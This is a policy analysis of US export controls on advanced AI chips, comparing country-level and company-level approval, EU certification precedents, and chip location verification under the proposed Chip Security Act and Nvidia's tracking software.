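Suppose an American and a German cloud company each build a data centre in Johor for 1,000 servers, which hold 8,000 H100s in total. The two buildings have the same guards, locks and software.

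| Transaction | American company | German company |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the servers for Johor | No licence, but a report | Licence |
| Moves half of them to its own site in Thailand | No licence, but a report | Licence |
| Sells them to a Malaysian company | Licence | Licence |
| Rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese-owned company for a language model | Licence | Licence |

If each chip would earn $2 an hour, the German company loses about $35 million in revenue by waiting 90 days for its licence. It can put off paying for the servers, but it may already be paying for the building and the power connection. Its customers can also sign with the American company in the meantime.

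A reasonable argument for the exclusion is that American courts can reach an American company's managers and assets, which makes a threat of punishment more believable than it would be against a company with no American business. BIS also learns from the company's reports where the chips have gone. But a headquarters in Texas doesn't show that a data centre in Johor is secure. The rule allows a new American company with careless guards to qualify and excludes a German company that has protected bank data for 20 years.

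The German company may be able to get round this through a subsidiary with a real headquarters in Virginia, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to companies headquartered in the United States *or* owned by a parent headquartered there. A Chinese group could not use the same route. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that a Chinese parent triggers the licence requirement wherever the recipient is.

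This exclusion would be more disruptive inside the EU. If the Commerce Secretary added Poland to the list, American cloud companies in Warsaw could keep importing chips while their Polish, German and French competitors had to apply for licences. The country-based rule would already treat Poland differently from Germany, and the exclusion would add a difference between American and European companies within Poland.

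### G42 and Humain

Exports of advanced AI chips to all six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council need American licences, so BIS can approve companies there one at a time. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

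That is about 2.1 billion TPP per company, or 2.7 times what the Diffusion Rule would have let all unapproved buyers in a Tier 2 country import over three years. The approvals did not cover other companies in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, which had to seek their own.

The Gulf states have a customs union, but it makes little difference when a licence names the buyer. G42 would also need permission to send some of its servers to Oman. The licence can't physically stop servers from crossing the border, but G42 has far more to lose by breaking the rules than a trader who buys one consignment and disappears.

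Both approvals involved relations with a government as well as a judgement about a company. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, and the announcement came a day after the Saudi crown prince visited the White House. The companies' closeness to their governments could make the promises more reliable, because the state's reputation is also at stake. It also makes the licences harder to withdraw, because withdrawing them would offend a partner government.

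G42's earlier history shows what a licensing country can demand of a company. Under American pressure, G42 sold its Chinese investments and began removing Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. It would have been hard to target one company's suppliers and investments so precisely with a country-level control.

The November rule's automatic exclusion for American companies covers only the five newly listed countries, not the Gulf. Microsoft, for example, needs a licence for chips in Abu Dhabi but only has to file a report for chips in Johor.

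### How the EU approves buyers of defence goods

The EU has tried approving companies to trade in defence goods, which its members control much more tightly than AI chips. These goods need a licence to move between member states, even within the single market. Directive 2009/43/EC tried to make such transfers easier for trusted buyers without abolishing the licences.

A company applies to its own government for a certificate. It has to show experience in defence work, make a senior executive personally responsible for transfers and exports, and commit in writing to respect any limits on re-export. The certificate lasts for up to five years, and officials must check the company at least every three years. All other members recognise the certificate.

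Each member must also publish a general licence for sales to certified companies. If a German manufacturer has a certificate, a Belgian supplier can use Belgium's general licence to send it the listed components without applying for each delivery. If Belgium sees a serious risk that the German manufacturer will break the conditions, it can suspend the licence for that company and ask Germany to investigate.

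Few companies have taken part. When the Commission evaluated the directive in 2016, well under a hundred had certificates. Member states' general licences covered different goods and carried different conditions, so a certificate that simplified purchases from Belgium might do little for purchases from Italy. Many suppliers also kept using the individual licences they already understood. In June 2025 the Commission proposed changes to simplify the system.

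Uptake was disappointing more because of the benefits certification offered than because of the vetting. A certificate for AI data centres would have the same problem if each member state decided for itself which chips a certified company could receive.

### Trusted traders at the border

The EU's customs programme for trusted companies has done much better. National customs offices vet businesses, and those they approve as authorised economic operators face fewer checks. Applicants need a good record on customs and tax, reliable accounts of their goods, and sound finances. A separate security authorisation also covers premises, staff and business partners. A company approved in Bulgaria gets the same status in Germany.

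About 18,000 companies hold an authorisation. In 2023 the European Court of Auditors judged the programme solid but found that member states applied it unevenly and that traders did not always receive the benefits they were due. The programme probably attracts more companies than the defence certificate because it is open to any kind of trader and saves time at every customs border.

The United States already relies on this European vetting. In 2012 it and the EU agreed to recognise each other's security programmes, so American customs officers treat a European company with a security authorisation as lower risk. The agreement covers authorisations from every EU member, including the 17 that the Diffusion Rule later left out of Tier 1.

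Accepting a Bulgarian approval for thousands of AI chips would be a much bigger step. Customs officers can still open a trusted trader's containers, and a wrong decision usually leads to one bad shipment. An approved data centre could receive chips for years and rent them to anyone not excluded by the conditions of its approval. The customs programme shows that Washington will accept assessments by every member state's authorities when the stakes are lower and it keeps the right to check.

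### Shell companies and new owners

Allowing chips to go only to approved companies is a better defence against shell companies than banning specific companies. BIS added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its Entity List on November 23, 2026, and three of them have "Megaspeed" in their names, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026). The people behind a banned company can register a new, unlisted one. Under an approval system, that new company would get no chips until it passed the review.

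In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to fix this weakness of the Entity List by extending its restrictions to companies owned at least 50 percent by listed ones (Lowenstein Sandler, *One Year Suspension of End-User Controls for Affiliates of Listed Entities*). Six weeks later it suspended the change until November 9, 2026, unless it extended the pause (BIS, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025). Even in force, the rule would not cover a company whose listed owner holds 49 percent and in practice makes the decisions.

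A buyer who can't get approval could purchase a company that already has it. The 2024 scheme required companies to report important changes, but a dishonest new owner might delay the report while the company placed a large order. To prevent this, a change of control could automatically suspend approval until officials had examined the new owner. That would slow ordinary takeovers, which are common in this business, though the buyer and seller could ask for a decision before completing the deal.

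Licensing individual firms also requires someone to find out who owns them. Senator Tom Cotton (2025) urged the Commerce Department to help Malaysia screen the ownership of its many new data centre companies. Malaysia would also have its own reason to do this, since a local screening system could give Washington grounds to relax the country-wide licence requirement.

### The advantage to large companies

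Oracle, the American cloud company, attacked the Diffusion Rule before and after BIS issued it. Its *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025) objected to requiring certificates and half-yearly reports even for sales to trusted countries. Its *America Last* (2025) listed Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle as likely applicants for universal status. Oracle had an obvious interest in selling more computing power with fewer conditions. But it expected to be able to qualify, so it was not complaining about being left out.

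A company with a large legal department can spread the cost of an application over hundreds of thousands of chips. For a company with one site and 2,000 chips, the same security plan, export-control training and customer reports could use up a noticeable share of its profit. Customers may then prefer an approved provider because its supply of chips is more reliable, which would help that provider grow further.

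The simplest remedy is to exempt small orders, as the Diffusion Rule did. The exemption has to count connected companies' orders together, or a smuggler can split a large purchase among several shell companies. Officials could also set looser requirements for small data centres, since a theft from one would involve fewer chips. Neither remedy helps a medium-sized European company that needs approval just as it starts trying to grow into a competitor to Microsoft.

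Approving companies individually, rather than by country, lets a company outside the trusted countries fix the problem that kept it out. Oracle wrote that Switzerland and Poland were on the list of trusted countries in a leaked draft but were missing from the final rule two weeks later. A Polish company could do nothing about that decision, but if BIS refused it validated status because of poor access controls, it could install better ones and apply again.

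### Approval that Washington can take away

Samsung and SK hynix, two South Korean chipmakers, used the older validated end user scheme to supply their factories in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) withdrew the approvals for both companies and for an American-founded factory in Dalian. The bureau gave 120 days' notice and did not accuse the companies of breaking any conditions. The withdrawal took effect on December 31, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security's order closing Validated End-User programme*.

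BIS estimated that suppliers would have to file another 1,000 licence applications a year, at about half an hour of paperwork each. The paperwork time greatly understates the cost to a chip factory, which can lose production while it waits for a machine or spare part. The US government gave Samsung and SK hynix annual licences for 2026, so the factories kept running, but the companies now had to plan around a yearly licensing decision.

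Friedman and O'Casey (2024) report in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* that BIS had already removed three other companies from the scheme in December 2024.

A European cloud company that relied on validated status would take the same risk. Chips it had already installed would keep working, but the company might be unable to replace failed ones or buy the next generation. Its government could protest, though South Korea's close alliance with the United States did not save the Korean approvals.

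Access granted to a country is not much more secure than access granted to a company. The Diffusion Rule would have moved Poland from free access to a cap with four months' notice. Withdrawing approval from one company also harms fewer people and starts a smaller diplomatic dispute than restricting a whole country. The threat of withdrawal is therefore more believable when a company has broken the rules, but withdrawal is also easier to use for other reasons. The United States could reduce that danger by publishing its grounds for withdrawal and giving companies a chance to correct faults, and it could still act at once in an emergency.

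### Who would do the inspecting

The reliability of a list of approved companies depends on how well those companies are checked. Suppose the EU had 300 data centres large enough to need approval, and two inspectors spent a week at each site twice a year. That would take 1,200 weeks of work, or about 27 full-time inspectors if each spent 44 weeks a year on visits. More people would have to review applications, trace owners and read reports. These numbers are invented, but site visits would probably cost little compared with the chips, since a single server costs more than an inspector's yearly salary.

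Checking what the customers are doing is harder, because a customer list does not show whether one of them is acting for somebody else. The data centre would have to investigate large customers continuously, and inspectors would mostly check the quality of those investigations.

Malaysia's experience shows why the host government needs the same information. In December 2026, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they had no proper records of Malaysia's chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). Malaysia has asked the United States for the importers' names. The monthly reports on American companies go to BIS, so the host government may not know which buildings to visit, even though it is best placed to visit them.

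### If an EU body did the approving

An EU body could examine a company once and approve its sites in every member state. A company approved for Frankfurt and Warsaw could then move servers between the two without asking either government, provided it updated a central register. As with a central licensing office, companies could not seek approval from the most lenient member state.

The EU could also deal with foreign ownership more easily than Spain, which has to treat the Shenzhen group's Irish subsidiary much like any other Irish company. The EU's legislature has more freedom to write ownership conditions into a common scheme. It did so for the European Defence Fund, which generally excludes companies controlled by non-EU countries or non-EU companies unless they give security guarantees.

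None of this would change American law by itself, so BIS would have to amend its regulations to exempt companies on the EU's list, and it would probably want a veto. If it could veto any company for any reason, European companies would depend on Washington as much as before and would also have to fill in a second application. A better compromise might give BIS a fixed period to object to a company. BIS could later suspend a company if it stated its evidence, while the EU body investigated.

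American officials would worry that the EU would favour European companies, just as Europeans suspect BIS of favouring American ones. Joint inspections would help ease both suspicions. A company whose EU approval was suspended could also demand reasons and challenge them in the EU's courts, a right companies mostly lack in the United States. The suspension would have to stay in force during the case, unless a judge ordered otherwise, so that court challenges didn't weaken the controls.

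A list of approved companies would be of little use while anyone in Germany or Poland could import the same chips without being on it. The EU and the United States would therefore have to require approval for large purchases throughout the single market, so European companies would face a new restriction before they saw any benefit. They might accept it as protection against another country list like the Diffusion Rule's, but only if the United States promised to exempt approved companies from any such list.

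## Verifying where chips are

Approving a company achieves little if nobody can tell whether its chips are still in its data centres. Evidence of their location can come from inspectors, company records, or the time a chip takes to respond to a message. The US Congress is close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips, and Nvidia is making some customers use its own software for this.

### Distance from delay

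Each advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key that it can use to prove its identity. To check a chip's location, a "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. When the answer arrives, the server stops the clock and checks the signature. The number is different each time, so a smuggler cannot replay an old answer.

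Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond (ms), and the message has to travel both ways:

greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200 km per ms ÷ 2

If the answer takes 10 ms, the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server. It may be much closer, because cables rarely run straight, and routers and signing the answer add time. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

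An owner who deliberately delays the reply only loosens this limit. Adding 40 ms to a 10 ms reply raises the limit from 1,000 km to 5,000 km, which is still correct but narrows down the chip's location less. Added delay can't make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Frankfurt, because the reply would have to arrive sooner. A faster connection could help a smuggler a little, since radio links and some newer fibres carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per ms. To set a limit that no connection could beat, a regulator would have to allow 1,500 km for a 10 ms reply.

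Satellite positioning is far more precise but is poorly suited to data centres. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often cannot get through the walls and are too easy to fake. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that authenticated satellite services, such as one from the EU's Galileo system, may be harder to fake, but using them would still require an aerial with a view of the sky.

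### Europe or East Asia, but not Germany or Poland

A reply rules out a place only if it arrives sooner than a signal could travel there and back. The table uses straight-line distances and the speed of light in fibre.

| Landmark server | Place to rule out | Distance | Reply must take less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Anywhere in China | over 5,000 km | 50 ms |
| Singapore | Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms |
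| Bangkok | Kunming, in south-west China | 1,280 km | 12.8 ms |
| Frankfurt | Warsaw | 890 km | 8.9 ms |
| Warsaw | Minsk, in Belarus | 475 km | 4.8 ms |
| Singapore | Johor Bahru, in Malaysia | 25 km | 0.25 ms |

The first three rows allow for ordinary network delays, but the last two do not. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), a study of how web browsers could check where a website is hosted, cites earlier measurements in which the edge of the network alone added about 5 ms, which would add 500 km to the limit. For a chip on the same street as a landmark in Warsaw, the timing check might therefore show only that the chip was within 500 km, a circle that includes Vilnius, Minsk and the Russian city of Kaliningrad.

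More landmarks help if they are close to the chip. The 2016 study's system picks three servers that surround the claimed location, and the chip must lie where all three circles overlap. But if a server in Warsaw is already used to locate a chip in Poland, adding one in Madrid narrows the area by almost nothing. To tell Singapore from Johor, or Poland from Belarus, a regulator would probably need a landmark inside or next to each data centre, and would have to make sure that nobody moved the landmark along with the chips.

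Software can also combine several delays to estimate the chip's most likely position. This estimate is usually more precise than the overlap of the circles, but an owner can distort it by delaying some replies more than others. A check on dishonest owners therefore has to rely on the outer limit, though the estimate is still useful for honest owners who want to show where their chips are.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates locating chips by network delay as highly feasible but relatively imprecise. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 study that proposed the method for export controls, also calls it much less precise than GPS, though precise enough to help with enforcement. It is precise enough if the aim is to keep chips out of China. But the AI Diffusion Rule capped chip exports to Poland and not to Germany, and delay measurements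 over the ordinary internet could not have shown reliably which of the two countries a chip was in.

This imprecision is partly an advantage for an economic union. A check that shows only that a chip is still in Europe suits a control at the EU's outer border, and it lets the Frankfurt company move its servers to Warsaw without triggering an alarm. The method is weakest along the EU's eastern border, where data centres in Poland and the Baltic states are only a few hundred kilometres from Russia and Belarus.

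### When a chip does not answer

A chip can't respond when it is switched off, in a warehouse or on a lorry, so the method misses diversion between export and installation, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Chips in some legitimate data centres can't respond either, because those sites are cut off from the internet for security reasons. A missing reply can result from theft, a broken cable or a planned repair, so somebody has to follow it up.

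A determined smuggler could also attack the check itself by using unusually fast connections or controlling a landmark server, as Avellar and Grunewald mention. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could also answer in the chip's place from somewhere else. These attacks all take more skill than flying a server abroad, and they become harder if there are many well-guarded landmarks and every chip has a registered address.

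Cost is not a serious obstacle. IAPS first estimated that a software-based system would take less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost higher, at up to $1 million for the chip software plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 42 AI servers at $300,000 each.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious. It concludes that combining signal delay with physical inspections is the best available approach, and that it would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs. But it finds significant shortcomings that it argues have received too little attention.

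### Inspections, inventories and returned chips

An inspector can confirm that a particular server is in a particular building, which signal delay cannot do. Checking every machine is rarely necessary. If a share *m* of the servers is missing and the inspector picks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is about:

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If 50 of a data centre's 1,000 servers are missing, an inspector who checks 60 has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only ten are missing, the chance falls to about 45 percent. Inspections are therefore good at catching large diversions, provided the inspector has a reliable list of what should be there and chooses which servers to check.

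Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, the scheme used non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers to replace servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors therefore need to check who is showing them around and whether the machines run. An inspector standing beside a chip could detect a replica by asking it to sign a number, because a replica has no valid key.

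Live video costs less than a visit, but the company could stage the scene or replace the feed with AI-generated images. Another option is to ask the owner to send in a few chips, chosen by serial number, within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald suggest American embassies and consulates as collection points. Data centres already replace failed chips routinely, so removing a few more would cause little disruption. One study that Avellar and Grunewald cite found a replacement rate of about 0.45 percent a year among 1,056 Nvidia chips.

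Meeting this deadline would not show which EU member state a chip was in. A lorry can take a chip from Frankfurt to the embassy in Warsaw overnight, without customs checks. A chip in Shenzhen would need a flight and have to clear EU customs, which makes the deadline much harder to meet. Like signal delay, a return request is a better test of whether a chip is in the EU than of whether it is in Poland. The courier's collection record could narrow the location further.

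| Method | Cost | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Low per chip once the system exists | The chip is within a certain distance | No answer from chips that are off or offline |
| On-site inspection | High | These servers were here and working that day | They can leave the next day |
| Video inspection | Moderate | Much the same, less reliably | Staged or synthetic video |
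| Return of random chips | Low for inspectors | The chip was close enough to arrive in time | Needs a register of owners and secure collection points |
| Inventory or company statement | Very low | What the owner's records contain | The owner can be careless or lie |

Avellar and Grunewald rate both signal delay and requests to mail chips in as highly effective, while CSET considers signal delay more robust. A sensible programme would use the cheap methods on every chip and send inspectors where the results looked odd. BIS has too few staff to inspect everything, and inspections in the EU could not simply rely on Euratom's inspectors, who cover only nuclear material.

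### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original Senate text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. By July, drafters had extended the deadline to one year, according to the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025).

On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act, as it announced in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga offered a further version as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

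That text, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, requires a "chip security mechanism" for AI data centre chips that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers abroad. Despite the name, the mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. Commerce can accept any of the following:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from an American-headquartered company or its subsidiary, if it keeps secure control of the chips, or from another company that Commerce considers reliable
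- signal-delay checks through a trusted landmark server
- any other method that gives Commerce significant confidence

The mechanism has to show whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", which means a country under a US arms embargo or any other that Commerce names. Moving a chip from Frankfurt to Warsaw doesn't meet that definition, so signal delay can establish most of what the bill requires. The move is still a re-export under US law, however, and older servers might need a mechanism before they could be moved.

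Commerce may vary the requirements by region and by company, so it could treat the EU as one region with one standard. It could also accept written statements from Germany but demand signal checks from Poland, which would divide the single market again, though much less severely than a cap on purchases. The second option on the list gives American cloud companies an advantage, because a German company can use it only if Commerce decides the company is reliable.

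The bill also requires Commerce to report whether it could relax the country-based controls for chips that carry these mechanisms. If Commerce relaxed them, a Polish buyer who accepted location checks might be exempt from a future restriction on Poland.

If the June deadlines survive and the president signs the bill this month, the timetable will be roughly this:

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
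| Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms | July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | September 2027 |
| Final rule and first requirements | December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | December 2028 |
| Requirement for stronger mechanisms, if Commerce wants one | December 2030 |

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this is far too slow given the speed of AI progress, and that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. The second criticism is serious because an owner who knows the date can bring servers back for the day or prepare replicas, though Commerce could fix this in the regulations. Rehman also wants it to be mandatory to record every exported chip's location and user, which the bill only allows.

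The June text is looser than the March version in one respect. The March version, as Rehman quotes it, said the final rule must require companies to report chips whose location the mechanism failed to confirm. In June, Huizenga changed the text to say that the rule "may" include this requirement. Without it, an owner could ignore a missing reply without BIS finding out.

### The defence bill in December 2026

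In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed its own defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

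Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first publicly supported the chip measures on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills in the defense bill. Congress expects to release the final text within days, and negotiators may have changed the details of Huizenga's June version.

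### What Nvidia says and what it has built

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November. He said Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing but responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not answer the magazine's requests to confirm this.

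Foster has an interest in the bill passing, and the account rests on one person's memory of private conversations. But other evidence supports it. Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing location checks that use communication delays. It is therefore hard to defend calling location verification infeasible, and fairer to call it untested, because nobody has published a large trial against people who were trying to cheat.

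Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025 as an optional tool for monitoring chips across data centres. It later became a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in South-East Asia, according to a report covered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for all "neocloud" providers (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) based outside the United States. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

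Nvidia's tracking tool infers a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) reports that Nvidia has given no start date and has not said whether the requirement covers chips already installed. According to the same report, the tool is neither a GPS tracker nor a remote off switch.

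Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the median estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024 alone. Its first users chose to install it, so they presumably did not include smugglers. The new requirement will reach less willing customers, but a shell company that buys through a reseller may never sign up. Within the EU, the requirement is the same in Frankfurt and Warsaw, but it burdens a German or Polish neocloud more than an American one with a data centre in the same city.

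### Who should hold the records

Somebody has to keep a record of where each chip should be, run the landmark servers and investigate missing replies. CSET recommends making one organisation responsible for the record, so that it isn't lost when a chip changes hands. It wants an independent operator certified by BIS to run the servers, because a company that checks its own customers has a conflict of interest.

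Nvidia could start soonest, since it already has the software and knows the first buyer of most chips. But it would lose sales by reporting good customers, and it can't verify where its competitors' chips are. BIS has the strongest reason to follow up a missing reply and the legal power to punish the owner. But it would also learn where Europe's AI data centres are, which European governments may not want any foreign agency to know.

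A member state can send police to a data centre the same afternoon, but it loses track of servers that move to another member state, as tax offices do now. Poland might see that a hundred chips had stopped responding in Warsaw without learning that they had started responding again in Frankfurt. An EU body could match the two events and close the case without further inquiries.

The EU body could keep the addresses and tell BIS only which chips it had failed to find after, say, two weeks. Without the addresses, American officials would find it harder to notice patterns themselves, such as one reseller's chips disappearing in several regions, so they would probably want the right to test random chips with their own landmark servers. European officials could reasonably ask for the same right over servers that BIS certified.

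EU law may require an arrangement like this. The Data Act requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU if that would conflict with European law. It is unclear whether this covers a provider's records of its own hardware. Huizenga's text requires Commerce to explain how its rules would work in countries with data privacy or data localisation laws, and to be flexible where those laws call for it.

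### Fear of hidden functions

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors, or hidden means of access, in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American proposals to track chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors and said it wanted "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

European buyers have reasons to worry too. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that attackers could exploit the new functions and that the damage could extend to allied countries. Techzine's *US authorities trace AI servers with hidden trackers* reports that American authorities have secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers. Police have used such devices for decades, and the targets were suspected smugglers, but the practice makes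 it harder to convince European buyers that a server contains no undisclosed components.

In the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, supporters of the bill respond that it explicitly forbids back doors and kill switches. This overstates the text. Huizenga's version only clarifies that it does not *direct* Commerce to require a kill switch or anything else that hinders the chip. It does not stop Nvidia from adding one or Congress from asking for one later. Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, and the system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. That would be much closer to an off switch than a signal-delay check is.

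The location check needs little access. The chip signs a number, and nobody has to read the customer's data or stop its programs. The more realistic danger is the software update that adds the function, because whoever can install it can also install others, as chip makers already can. European security agencies could reduce the risk by examining the code before data centres install it, and a data centre that refused outside connections could choose inspections instead.

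Chips could instead check on one another. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an engineer describes systems that regularly confirm that their neighbours are still present. This would detect the theft of a few servers without disclosing to outsiders where the rest were, but not the owner moving the entire cluster.

### The right place and the wrong customer

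Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context. This is correct for renting but goes too far for smuggling, since an H100 that turns up in Shenzhen without a licence is a problem in almost any context. With renting, a Shenzhen group's Irish subsidiary could use 1,000 H100s near Zaragoza, and every chip would pass a location check by responding to a landmark server in Madrid within a few milliseconds.

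The remote-access rule makes the provider responsible for knowing who the customer is, and none of the methods for locating chips can check whether it does. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors compare the computing power a cloud company has with what it supplies to each customer. If a provider near Zaragoza owned 2,000 H100s and its contracts accounted for only 1,200, the auditors could ask who was using the other 800. They would need to see the provider's contracts and usage records, which is more intrusive than measuring a delay. They would also still have to find out who owned the customers.
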